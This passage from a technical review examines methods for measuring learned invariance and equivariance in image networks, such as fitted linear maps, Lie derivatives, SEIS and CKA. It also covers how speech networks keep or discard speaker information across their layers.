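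An unrestricted matrix has too many entries to estimate well, about a million even for a small patch of hand-designed features. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore built a map that first moves the activity at each position to where the transformation sends it, then recomputes each channel as a weighted sum of the channels in a small neighbourhood. For deeper layers, they got better results by inserting the map into the network and fitting it so that the remaining layers classified transformed images correctly than by fitting it to reproduce the activations.

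AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers, misclassified 43% of ordinary photographs and 75% of photographs turned by 90 degrees. A map fitted to compensate for the rotation reduced the error on turned photographs to 44% when inserted after the first layer and to 53% when inserted after the fifth. Most of the information that AlexNet needed to classify the turned photographs was therefore still present, in rearranged form, in all five layers.

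The ten points of error that remained at the fifth layer could reflect lost information or a rearrangement that a linear map cannot express. Recovering the accuracy shows only that information about the category survived, so a layer could lose information about the texture of a dog's coat under rotation and still pass this test.

The fitted map also gives a measure of invariance. Each row of the matrix gives the weights for computing one channel's new activity from the old activity of all the channels. If nearly all the weight in a row is on the channel itself, the map leaves that channel alone. To score this, Lenc and Vedaldi divide the length of the row by its length without the channel's own weight. A row with a weight of 3 on its own channel and 4 on one other scores 5/4 = 1.25. If the other weight is 0.5 instead, the score is about 6.1.

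They then replaced the highest-scoring rows with rows that pass the channel through unchanged, and counted how many they could replace before classification became more than 5% worse. The channels whose rows they could replace within this limit count as approximately invariant.

| AlexNet layer | Channels invariant to a left–right flip | Channels invariant to a 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 44% |
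| 2 | 51% | 11% |
| 3 | 62% | 31% |
| 4 | 89% | 26% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 22% |

The map moves the positions before it mixes the channels, so a channel is called "invariant" here if it detects the same feature in its new place, even though its grid of activity turns with the picture. For most channels in the later layers, a 90-degree rotation also required mixing with other channels. A score that only turns each grid back would not detect this.

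Quiroga and colleagues object that the method handles only linear maps with a constant added, needs a separate optimisation, and produces results that are hard to interpret. The first objection is the most serious when a fit is poor. In *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) fitted linear maps from the single vector with which DINOv2 summarises an image to the vector for the transformed image. On held-out image pairs, the maps explained 79% of the variation in the second vector for a ten-pixel shift, 45% for a 30-degree rotation within the picture, and 32% for a 30-degree turn that brought hidden parts of the object into view.

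Lyu and colleagues also fitted orthogonal maps, which can rotate or reflect a representation but can't stretch or shrink it. For the turn in depth, the best orthogonal map scored −0.03, slightly worse than always guessing the average. A negative score doesn't rule out a linear rule, though they treat it as proof that none exists. Suppose two numbers have the same spread and a correlation of 0.4. The best linear prediction of one from the other explains 0.4² = 0.16 of its variation. An orthogonal map can only keep the first number or flip its sign, so its best score is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. The low linear scores show that a linear rule captures only part of the change, and a nonlinear rule might capture the rest.

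Linear maps fit much better for transformations that a network has learned to handle. In the small classifiers of Shahverdi and colleagues, the typical error of a map fitted at the second layer, relative to the size of the response, was 5% to 6% for left–right mirroring, which training had encouraged, and about 40% for turning the picture upside down, which it had not.

### The response to an infinitesimal transformation

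Fitting a map requires a large set of images and a separate fit for each layer and each transformation. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid fitting by measuring what happens under an extremely small transformation. Let gₜ be a rotation of the image by a small angle t, and let hₜ be the change that an equivariant function's output should then undergo. The Lie derivative of f is

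ℒf(x) = d/dt [ hₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx) ] at t = 0.

The Lie derivative measures how fast the output departs from its original value when one rotates the image slightly and then undoes the expected change in the output. It is zero for an equivariant function. If f returns class scores, the scores should stay the same, so hₜ does nothing and the Lie derivative measures the failure of invariance. The local equivariance error is the squared length of this derivative, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images.

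The derivative obeys a chain rule. In a two-layer network, the total error is the second layer's own error plus the first layer's error, which the second layer may enlarge or shrink. Gruver and colleagues used this rule to divide a network's error among its layers. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from nonlinear functions and from downsampling, which reduces the grid's resolution. Vision transformers cut the image into patches, then compute each patch's representation using information from all the others. In these networks, the initial cutting step contributed the most error.

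Gruver and colleagues attribute most of this error to aliasing, which happens when a grid is too coarse for the pattern it samples. Suppose a striped pattern repeats seven times across a strip, and a layer samples it at eight evenly spaced points. The eight values are identical to those of a pattern that repeats only once. If the stripes shift by one-seventh of the strip's width, the striped pattern looks the same as before, so the eight values don't change. A pattern that repeated once would have visibly moved by one-seventh of the width, so the layer's activity doesn't follow the image's movement. Nonlinear functions can cause the same problem because they create finer detail than the grid can represent.

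Gruver and colleagues compared architectures across 410 image classifiers available in 2022. More accurate models tended to have less error under small shifts, rotations and shears. Among models of similar accuracy, this error did not differ significantly between convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers, which combine information across patches and then across channels using ordinary fully connected layers. This was surprising because researchers had often credited convolution, which applies the same filters at every position, with making networks equivariant to shifts. Blurring activations before downsampling to prevent aliasing helped less than using a larger model, more data or a better training procedure.

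A local measure may not predict what happens under a large transformation, so Gruver and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures and shifts of up to ten pixels. They found similar trends. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the local measure to test whether a network behaves the same when the sampling frequency of its input changes.

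The method's weak point is that the researcher has to supply hₜ. The right choice is obvious for class scores, so this weakness doesn't affect the comparison of the 410 models. For intermediate layers, Gruver and colleagues assumed that the grid of activations rotates with the image and that the channels do not mix. This assumption doesn't affect the network's total error, because the assumed changes cancel between one layer and the next, but it does affect how the error is divided among layers. If a small rotation mixes two channels and the next layer unmixes them, the method assigns error to both layers even though the network as a whole makes none.

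Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, show how badly a wrong hₜ can distort the result. They tested four networks that process sets of points, one of them exactly equivariant to rotation by design. Their version of the error, which divides by the size of the response, was 0.25 for an untrained network, 0.37 for one trained on rotated examples, 0.64 for one trained without them, and 1.00 for the exactly equivariant network. This is almost the reverse of the correct order. The untrained network did well partly because its output hardly changed with its input. The exactly equivariant network did badly because the test assumed the wrong change in its output. With the correct hₜ, its Lie derivative would be zero by definition.

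### Separate scores for equivariance and invariance

Lin and colleagues designed SEIS (subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores), a four-step method, for layers whose activations form a grid with several channels at each position. It doesn't require a specified rule or a separately trained map.

1. Arrange a layer's activations for a batch of images in a matrix with one row for each grid position and one column for each channel of each image. Do the same for the transformed images.
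2. Compress each matrix to the combinations of positions that account for 99% of its variance, which removes noise.
3. Apply canonical correlation analysis. This finds a weighting of positions before the transformation and another after it, so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the columns. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
4. Average the results over the r pairs to get the two scores.

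If ρᵢ is the correlation of pair i, and wᵢ and vᵢ are its weightings before and after, the scores are

equivariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ

invariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

The cosine is 1 if the two weightings are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap. Both weightings must refer to the same grid positions, so the compressed weightings need mapping back to the grid first, which the printed formula omits. Suppose a strip has three positions and the transformation moves everything one place along, with the last position returning to the start. A weighting entirely on position 1 before the shift can pair with a weighting entirely on position 2 after it. This pair has a correlation of 1 and a cosine of 0, so it adds to the equivariance score but not to the invariance score.

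Lin and colleagues checked the method by transforming a layer's activations directly, so they knew what the scores should show. Both scores were close to 1 when nothing changed. Shifts, rotations and rescalings lowered the invariance score sharply but left the equivariance score above 0.85. Both scores were nearly zero for unrelated activations.

They then applied small random rotations, shifts and changes of size to images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and measured invariance and equivariance in the layers of a ResNet-18. The invariance score rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to about 0.34 in the deepest. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth. Both patterns appeared within the first ten passes through the training data and changed little afterwards.

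Training on transformed images (augmentation) raised both scores. In the deepest layers, equivariance rose from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two properties don't have to trade off. But part of the joint rise follows from the formulas, because both scores contain the same correlations. Dividing invariance by equivariance gives the average cosine, weighted by correlation, which was about 0.62 without augmentation and 0.66 with it. Augmentation therefore mainly strengthened the correlation between the old and new activations, and had a much smaller effect on how closely their positions matched.

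The architecture also affected the scores. Lin and colleagues measured several networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Network | Equivariance from early to late layers | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.94, falling to 0.51 | low in the middle layers, 0.14 at the end |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.44, rising to 0.59, then 0.47 | between 0.03 and 0.06 throughout |
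| Mixer-B/16 | 0.36, rising to about 0.60 | 0.03, rising to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

EfficientNet-B0 had the highest final invariance of the convolutional networks, at 0.28. The transformer's equivariance depends partly on the position labels it adds to its patches. Removing, shuffling or randomising those labels lowered the average from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47.

These results are compatible with the finding of Gruver and colleagues that transformers and convolutional networks of similar accuracy are about equally equivariant. Gruver and colleagues measured changes in the class scores, while Lin and colleagues measured the patches and left out the class token, an extra list of numbers that many vision transformers use to classify the whole picture. A transformer can keep detailed position information in its patches while its class token changes very little.

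Equivariance can also return in later layers if the network has connections that bypass the layers where it was lost. Lin and colleagues found this in U-Net, a network for outlining objects, which uses skip connections to carry activations from early layers directly to late ones. In the second half of the network, equivariance first fell and then recovered, whereas in a similar network without skip connections it continued to fall.

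SEIS can also mistake rearranged information for lost information when a transformation mixes channels, because its matrix pairs each channel before the transformation with the same channel afterwards. If a quarter turn swaps the activity of a vertical-edge and a horizontal-edge channel, SEIS compares the vertical edges in the original picture with the vertical edges in the turned one, which were horizontal before. Schlesinger and colleagues showed this in steerable networks, where rotating the input moves activity around the grid and mixes channels according to an exact rule. The equivariance score stayed high when they only rotated the grid, but dropped as if information had been lost when they applied the exact rule.

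The fall in equivariance with depth in the ResNets may therefore come from both lost information and mixing among channels. The tests used rotations of at most 15 degrees, which probably limits the mixing. But AlexNet's later layers needed a lot of mixing for a 90-degree rotation, so a low SEIS equivariance score does not prove that a layer has lost information.

### Testing whether each representation determines the other

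Schlesinger and colleagues propose a test that makes no assumption about the form of the rearrangement. Let Y be a layer's representation of a randomly chosen image and Y′ its representation of the same image after the transformation. Write H(Y) for the entropy of Y, the average number of bits needed to specify its value. The normalised mutual information is

NMI = 2 I(Y; Y′) / ( H(Y) + H(Y′) ).

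The score is 1 when each representation determines the other exactly, and 0 when they are independent. If the layer is equivariant, an invertible rule connects Y and Y′, so the score must be 1, and any lower score rules out exact equivariance.

They tested this on edge filters, using all 65,536 black-and-white images of four by four pixels. To keep the number of possible outputs manageable, they marked each filter output as above or below a common median and added up the marks in each quarter of the grid. The Sobel-X filter, like the four-pixel filter, detects vertical edges by comparing left with right. It scored 1.0 at 180 degrees, where the rotation flips the sign of the output as well as turning the grid. A measure that turned the grid back and computed a distance would have reported a large error there because of the sign change. At 90 degrees, the outputs before and after rotation shared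 only 1.27 of their 6.49 bits, for a score of 0.195. The Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its surroundings without favouring any direction, scored 1.0 at every quarter turn.

Schlesinger and colleagues stress that a perfect score is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient. A layer that encrypted its input would score 1, because the encrypted image determines the encrypted rotated image. But the rule connecting the two encrypted images would be very complicated, and no linear operator could express it. A perfect score on every input and every transformation in a group would be enough if any invertible rule were acceptable. However, equivariance is usually defined more strictly, and real tests cover only a sample of inputs.

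If every image in the sample produces a unique output, any pairing of originals with transformed copies is one-to-one, even a random one. Schlesinger and colleagues showed this by keeping all sixteen marks for each image instead of the four sums. The Laplacian then gave 45,707 different outputs. After they shuffled the pairs at random, the mutual information was still 14.4 bits, compared with 0.8 bits for the shuffled sums. This is a serious problem in practice because a real layer has hundreds or thousands of units with finely graded values, so almost every image has a unique representation and almost any layer would pass the test.

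For real networks they use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For a set of images, one takes the dot product of every pair of representations, after subtracting the average representation, and puts the results in a table K. The same calculation on the transformed images gives a table K′. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / ( ‖K‖ ‖K′‖ ).

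Alignment depends only on which images have similar representations. Rotating or reflecting all the representations together doesn't change any dot product, so the alignment stays at 1. This covers sign changes and channel swaps, including the mixing in steerable networks that SEIS missed. Among the four point-processing networks, the exactly equivariant one ranked first by alignment and the untrained one last. Schlesinger and colleagues tested six kinds of task and found that training on rotated examples raised the last layer's alignment in most cases, but not when the task was to colour black-and-white pictures.

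Alignment can fall even when a transformation only rearranges a layer's outputs and loses no information. Suppose three images give the outputs −1, 0 and 1, and the transformation changes these to 0, −1 and 1. Swapping the first two values back recovers the originals, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. But for single numbers the alignment is the square of the correlation, which is 0.5 here, so the alignment falls from 1 to 0.25. When Schlesinger and colleagues relabelled the filter outputs at random, without merging any, the alignment fell close to the level for shuffled pairs while the mutual information score stayed at 1.

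They argue that such scrambling is unlikely to matter much for real networks. In a network designed to be equivariant to rotation, one can always choose coordinates in which the rule for each layer is orthogonal. They assume that this holds approximately for networks that learn equivariance from examples. Squared quantities, which are common in real networks, are an intermediate case. If a rotation replaces a with (a + b)/√2, the new square contains the product ab, which no linear map can compute from a² and b². In a test with an exactly equivariant filter whose output included squares, fitted linear maps left errors of about 0.7, compared with 1 for shuffled pairs. Alignment was 0.74, compared with 0.007 for a filter that was not equivariant.

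Alignment can also stay high when a layer has lost information. Schlesinger and colleagues reduced the resolution of a steerable network's activations, which causes aliasing, and measured the equivariance error using the rule built into the network. The error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, but only to 0.153 when they blurred the activations before reducing the resolution. The alignment was about 0.999 in all three cases. The loss changed every representation slightly but hardly affected which images resembled each other.

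## What speech networks keep and discard about the speaker

No simple operation on a recording changes only the speaker. Speech researchers therefore mostly study groups of recordings, such as many people saying one word or one person saying many words, and measure how a network arranges the groups.

### Word manifolds and speaker manifolds

In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020) treated each group of representations as a manifold, a cloud of points in the space of a layer's activity. A word manifold contains the representations of one word spoken by 50 people, and a speaker manifold contains those of 50 words spoken by one person. For 50 manifolds of each type, they measured how easily a plane could separate them at each layer.

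The measurement starts by assigning each of P manifolds at random to one of two sides, then checks whether some plane puts every point of every manifold on its assigned side. This nearly always works if there are many features and nearly always fails if there are few. Let N be the number of features at which half of the random assignments work. The manifold capacity is

α = P/N.

For example, if 50 words need 250 features, the capacity is 0.2. A plane can split about two unrelated points per feature, so the capacity would be 2 if each manifold were a single point. If the 50 points in each manifold were unrelated, the plane would have to split 50 times as many points, and the capacity would be 2/50 = 0.04.

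Capacity depends on two properties of the manifolds. The radius R is a manifold's size relative to the distance of its centre from the average of all the data. The dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which the manifold spreads. Both count only the points that constrain the separating plane. For ball-shaped manifolds in random positions,

1/α = (1/(1 + R²)) ∫ (R√D − t)² φ(t) dt,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs from −∞ to R√D. A radius of 0 gives α = 2, as it should. With a radius of 1, increasing the dimension from 4 to 9 lowers α from 0.40 to 0.20, so manifolds can become harder to separate without getting any larger.

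Stephenson and colleagues measured word manifolds in a convolutional network that names the word in the middle of a two-second clip, and in Deep Speech 2, a recogniser that outputs letters. In both networks, training made the manifolds smaller and lower-dimensional in the later layers, and their capacity rose. In Deep Speech 2, capacity reached about 1.4 times the lower bound over the whole clip, and 3.6 times at the moment when the words were easiest to separate. Neither network showed this rise before training.

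The speaker manifolds changed in the opposite way. In the convolutional network, their capacity fell with depth and ended up lower than in the untrained network. In Deep Speech 2, it fell only in the recurrent layers, which make up the second half of the network and carry information along the recording. Training left the radius of the speaker manifolds unchanged but increased their dimension.

As a control, the researchers trained the same convolutional design to name speakers. In this network, speaker capacity rose with depth, and words were more tangled in the final layers than before training. The word network therefore lost speaker capacity because of its task, not because of the recordings or the design. A network trained on both tasks separated words and speakers, but neither as well as a network trained on that task alone.

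Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the word networks discard speaker information, but capacity can't support a claim that strong. Low capacity means that separating the speakers with a plane takes many features, and these layers have many. Even at the lower bound of 0.04, 1,250 features would be enough for half of the random assignments of 50 speakers to two classes, and the researchers used 5,000 random projections of each layer. They also trained ordinary linear classifiers on Deep Speech 2 and found similar trends on held-out examples. This strengthens the evidence that the speaker became harder to read with depth, but it doesn't show that the information was gone.

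### Speech rebuilt from each layer

Another test turns a layer's activity back into sound. In *What Does a Network Layer Hear?* (2019), Li, Yuan and Lee trained a small network for each layer of a speech recogniser to reconstruct the spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, from that layer's activity. Each small network received the activity for only one moment at a time, so it could not use the rest of the recording to fill in what the layer had lost.

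They then gave pairs of rebuilt recordings to a speaker-verification system, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person. They report its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts pairs from different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects pairs from the same speaker. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

| Source of the speech | Equal error rate |
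|---|---|
| Original recordings | 3.3% |
| Convolutional layer 1 | 4.4% |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 7.2% |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 16.5% |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 30.0% |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 48.1% |

Human listeners heard two speakers, then a third clip, and had to say which of the two was speaking in it. Their errors also rose sharply after the first recurrent layer.

The decoder could combine a layer's units nonlinearly, so this evidence isn't limited to what a weighted sum can pick up. It has other limits. Training rewarded the decoder for a low average error, so if the voice has only a small effect on the activity, the best strategy is to produce something like an average voice. The verification system had learned from natural speech, and might do badly on any muffled recording. The intelligibility of the rebuilt speech also fell with depth. An error of 48% therefore shows that this decoder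 could not rebuild the voice from the last layer, which may still have contained traces of it. (A stricter method searches for a sound that reproduces a layer's activations, known as a metamer, instead of training a decoder to guess the original.)

### Training a network to ignore the speaker

If speech recognisers already discard speaker information, training them to discard more might improve word recognition, especially for new speakers. *To Reverse the Gradient or Not* (Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a recogniser with 17 convolutional layers, trained on 81.5 hours of speech from 283 people.

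They first trained speaker probes on an ordinary version of the network, after layers 2, 8 and 15. Accuracy fell with depth, although nothing in the training had mentioned the speaker. They then attached a speaker classifier at one of these depths during training and used the combined loss

L = L_text − λ L_speaker,

where L_text measures errors in the transcript, L_speaker measures errors in naming the speaker, and λ sets the balance. The speaker classifier adjusts its own weights to reduce L_speaker. The layers below it adjust theirs to increase it, because of the minus sign. This is adversarial training: the lower layers try to produce representations from which the classifier cannot name the speaker. In practice, the program reverses the sign of the classifier's gradient before passing it down. Reversing it from the start could make training diverge, so the researchers trained the recogniser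 and the classifier separately first.

Changing the minus to a plus gives multi-task training, which encourages the lower layers to keep the speaker. This made it possible to compare opposite pressures on the same design:

| Training | Word errors, development set | Word errors, test set |
|---|---|---|
| No speaker classifier | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| Six versions with one | 9.8–10.1% | 5.6–5.9% |

The six versions train the network either to discard speaker information (adversarial training) or to keep it, at each of three depths. Neither approach had much effect on recognition, and Adi and colleagues suggest that both act as general constraints on the weights. They also tried adversarial training with 35 extra hours of untranscribed speech from 132 more speakers. This lowered letter errors on the development set from 7.2% to between 6.8% and 6.9%, but word errors on the test set rose slightly,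 to between 6.0% and 6.3%.

A later method had more success with networks trained without transcripts. Chang and Glass (2023), in *R-Spin*, started from WavLM, one such network. They made a second version of each recording by randomly shifting its pitch and vocal-tract resonances, so that it sounded like another person. They then trained the network to assign both versions to the same sound clusters. Speaker probes on its top layers became much less accurate. A small recogniser trained on top of the frozen network misidentified 8.2% of speech sounds in clean recordings, compared with 10.3% for the original WavLM.

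R-Spin also adds noise to its training recordings, but an earlier version of the method without noise reached the same 8.2%, so the noise doesn't explain the gain. The clustering might, since it teaches the network to group sounds as well as to ignore the voice. The difference from the 2018 result also makes sense, because Adi and colleagues trained their whole network on transcripts, so it could learn which speaker differences to ignore, while Chang and Glass trained a small recogniser that had to work with the output of a frozen network.

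### Speakers in the late layers of newer networks

In October 2026, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, reported that the late layers of widely used speech networks still identify speakers well. They averaged each layer's activity over a whole recording and trained a speaker probe on the result. Three of their networks learn from speech without transcripts. The fourth, Whisper, learns to transcribe. With 20 Mandarin speakers from a collection called AISHELL-1, for whom guessing would be right 5% of the time, the accuracies were:

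| Network | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| HuBERT | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Whisper | 97.5% | 92.0% |

The drop was larger with 98 speakers from AISHELL-3. WavLM's accuracy fell from about 97% in the early layers to 76% in the last four. Speaker information also became less concentrated. When the researchers reduced each layer to its 32 main directions of variation, accuracy fell from 95.8% at the start of the network to 62.7% at the end.

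This need not contradict the manifold result, since both show the speaker becoming harder to identify with depth and differ only in how much harder. The training objectives may be part of the reason. WavLM is trained partly on recordings with other speech mixed in, so it has to tell voices apart and needs information about the speaker. That can't be the whole explanation, because Whisper is trained to transcribe and still scored 92%.

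The measurements also differ. Averaging over a recording cancels much of the variation between words but leaves anything constant about the voice. If the variation from moment to moment were independent, averaging 100 moments would shrink it tenfold without changing the speaker's contribution. Stephenson and colleagues did not average, and they counted how many features a plane needs to separate speakers, whereas a probe can use every feature in the layer. A layer can therefore have a low speaker capacity and a high probe accuracy. The probe was also trained on other recordings of the same people, so it could use anything that stayed constant across them, possibly including the microphone or the room. Zhou, Wang and colleagues caution that their scores don't measure how well a system would recognise people outside the training set.

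In some networks, even this type of probe fails. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues studied Gemma-4-12B in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026). This language model receives short pieces of raw sound that no separate speech network has processed. A probe identified the speaker from about 460 candidates with 99.7% accuracy at layer 6, 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at layer 48, where guessing would give 0.2%. The dataset has only ten recordings per speaker, so the probe could have missed a weak signal.

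The same layers also lost most of the readable information about phones, the individual vowels and consonants, so the network was not simply discarding the voice to keep the words. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the phone score fell from 0.65 at layer 11 to 0.08 at layer 48. A probe for the speaker's gender, however, scored 0.998 at both its best layer and the last layer.

A network can lose some information about a speaker while keeping the rest. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) studied versions of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 that they had trained further to transcribe speech. Age and gender became much harder to read from the later layers, but dialect, ethnicity and whether the person was a native speaker remained about as easy to read as before. Adversarial training against speaker identity made age and gender even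 harder to read and had little effect on the other traits. The researchers designed their probes to avoid memorising individual voices, which would have inflated the scores.

Herron and colleagues' explanation is that age and gender mainly affect the sound of the voice, while dialect and native language affect pronunciation. One speaker's vowel in "bet" can sound like another's in "bat". Dialect can satisfy the formal definition of a nuisance, because knowing it gives no information about which word a person will say. But it can help a recogniser interpret the sounds, so a network that discarded dialect too early would make more mistakes. Herron and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks tuned for transcription lost speaker identity almost entirely in their final layers, a much greater loss than the Whisper probes showed.

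The depth at which speaker attributes are easiest to read varies between networks as well. Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, compared 17 Transformers with 7 Conformers, which add convolution to each Transformer layer. On average, accent was easiest to read 57% of the way through the Transformers and 35% of the way through the Conformers. They attribute the difference mainly to architecture, but 12 of the 17 Transformers are versions of Whisper. Splitting their figures by model gives a different picture:

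| Networks | Gender easiest to read at | Accent easiest to read at |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper (12) | 34% of depth | 67% of depth |
| Other Transformers (5) | 15% | 34% |
| Conformers (7) | 16% | 35% |

Without Whisper, the Transformers and Conformers are almost the same on both measures. For these two attributes, Whisper's training seems a more likely cause of the difference than the Transformer design, although five networks are too few to be sure.

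### Separate directions for speakers and sounds

A layer can keep information about the speaker without interfering with speech recognition if it stores voices and speech sounds along different directions, as toy layer B did with its two numbers. Liu, Tang and Goldwater looked for this arrangement in networks that learn by predicting the next moments of a recording (*Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, 2023).

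Researchers averaged a layer's activity over all the speech from each of 40 people to get speaker centroids, and over all examples of each of 39 phones to get phone centroids. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which each set of centroids varied most, then compared the speaker directions with the phone directions by the absolute value of their cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions. For the top 20 speaker directions in their largest network, the absolute cosine with the closest phone direction averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26.

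This number is less impressive than it looks, because random directions in a 512-dimensional layer are nearly perpendicular anyway. The best match among 39 random directions would average about 0.11. Comparison with an untrained network is more informative. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the first two speaker directions were very strongly aligned with the first two phone directions before training, and that training separated them.

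A table of cosines is hard to summarise, and it gives a minor direction as much weight as a major one. Mohamed and colleagues therefore introduced a single score, cumulative residual variance:

1. Compute the speaker centroids and the phone centroids.
2. Find the main directions of the speaker centroids, and put them in order of how much speaker variance each accounts for.
3. Remove these directions from the phone centroids one at a time. After each removal, record how much of the speaker variance the removed directions account for in total, and how much of the phone variance is left.
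4. Plot the remaining phone variance against the removed speaker variance, and take the area under the curve.

If speakers and phones share no directions, removing the speaker directions leaves all the phone variance, and the score is 1. Now suppose the speaker centroids vary along two directions, which account for 70% and 30% of their variance, and 60% of the phone variance lies along the second. Removing the first direction leaves all the phone variance, and removing the second leaves 40% of it, so the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. If that 60% lay along the first direction instead, only 40% of the phone variance would remain after the first removal, and the score would be 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.4. Overlap with a major speaker direction therefore lowers the score more than the same overlap with a minor one.

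All six trained networks in the 2024 comparison had high scores. One untrained network also had fairly high scores in its last layers, so some of the separation doesn't need training. Within each trained network, layers with higher scores tended to be those where a probe identified phones more accurately. The rank correlation was between 0.54 and 0.78 in the five Transformers, and 1.0 in the sixth network, which has far fewer layers.

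Phone accuracy was better predicted by how evenly the phones spread over the available directions than by how separate they were from the voice. This evenness is scored by removing the phone directions from the phone centroids themselves, and the score's correlation with phone accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.90 in the individual networks. Spacing sounds well apart may therefore matter more for recognising them than keeping them separate from the voice. However, these correlations are across layers that differ in many other ways, so they can't show that either property causes the better accuracy.

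Removing the speaker directions and testing what remains is more direct. For a representation z and a speaker direction v of length 1, Liu and colleagues computed

z′ = z − (zᵀv)v,

which sets the activity along v to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. They did this for all 40 speaker directions, then trained new linear probes on single moments of speech:

| Network | Speaker errors before | Speaker errors after | Phone errors before | Phone errors after |
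|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC-big | 0.45% | 82.3% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| CPC-small | 10.2% | 84.7% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| APC | 15.5% | 85.5% | 36.3% | 36.8% |

The probes lost most of their ability to identify speakers but almost none of their ability to identify phones. Some speaker information survived, since the probes' speaker error stayed below the 97.5% expected from guessing among 40 people. A nonlinear probe might have recovered more. Subtracting each speaker's average representation is simpler than removing a set of directions and achieves much of the same effect. It raised the speaker error in CPC-big to 76%, so a voice acts largely as a constant offset added to the representation of everything the person says.

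Removing the directions also made sounds easier to match across speakers. The researchers tested how often a short sequence of sounds was closer to a slightly different sequence than to the same sequence from another speaker. In CPC-big, this error fell from 4.1% to 3.8%. The directions also partly carried over to new speakers. When the researchers removed 57 directions found using 251 other speakers, the speaker error on the original 40 speakers was still 65.5%, and the matching error was again 3.8%.

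Adversarial training may sometimes move information to new directions instead of removing it. Herron and colleagues trained a version of WavLM with an objective that encouraged speaker information at layer 10 and penalised it at layer 21. In one of their datasets, the directions for gender and native-speaker status overlapped strongly with the main speaker directions at layer 10, but less at layer 21. They interpret this as the network keeping both attributes in directions where the adversarial classifier was less likely to detect them. The evidence for this is stronger for native-speaker status, which remained readable in late layers, than for gender, which adversarial training made harder to read.

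These results don't show whether the network itself uses the speaker directions, because after removing them Liu and colleagues retrained a separate probe instead of running the network's later layers on the changed activity.

### How much of a layer the speaker explains

A probe's accuracy also doesn't measure how much of a layer's activity depends on the speaker. Suppose toy layer B stored the speaker as 0 or 0.1 instead of 0 or 1. A linear probe would still identify the speaker every time, but the speaker would account for only 1% of the layer's variance, and the word for the other 99%.

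Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured this share by reversing the probe. Their encoding probe uses linear regression to predict a layer's activity from known properties of the recording: acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness, the probability of each phone, the speaker's identity, the grammar, and the words. The score is the unexplained variance,

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total squared variation),

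which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 if the properties are no help. The researchers then left out the speaker's identity, fitted the regression again and recorded how much the score rose. If it went from 0.40 to 0.45, the speaker would account for 5% of the layer's variance beyond what the other properties explain. This also deals with overlapping properties. If pitch could stand in completely for the speaker's identity, leaving out the identity would not raise the score.

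They applied both types of probe to wav2vec 2.0. The ordinary probe's accuracy in naming speakers, with each speaker weighted equally, was 70% at layer 3, about 46% at layer 6 and 94.5% at layer 12. The recovery by layer 12 fits a pattern that Herron and colleagues describe in networks trained without transcripts, whose last layers come to resemble their first ones again. Phone accuracy peaked at 70.3%. The two peaks are not on a common scale, because naming one of 251 speakers is a different problem from naming one of a few dozen phones, so they don't show that the network represents voices more strongly than sounds.

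Results from the encoding probe suggested nearly the opposite, since leaving out the speaker's identity raised the unexplained variance less than leaving out the acoustic measurements or the phones did. Speaker identity accounted for even less of the variance in a version of the network tuned for transcription, although an ordinary probe could still identify speakers from its top layers more accurately than the baseline. A probe can be very accurate using only a small part of a layer's activity, which may also explain the late-layer results of Zhou, Wang and colleagues.

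Comparisons between properties need care, because a longer description can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues shortened their description of the words from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution fell to about 57% of its earlier value. Description length probably doesn't explain the speaker's small share, since the probe had a separate number for every speaker and only 25 acoustic measurements. The speaker may still be important to the network despite its small share of the variance, because the next layer can give a small signal a large weight.

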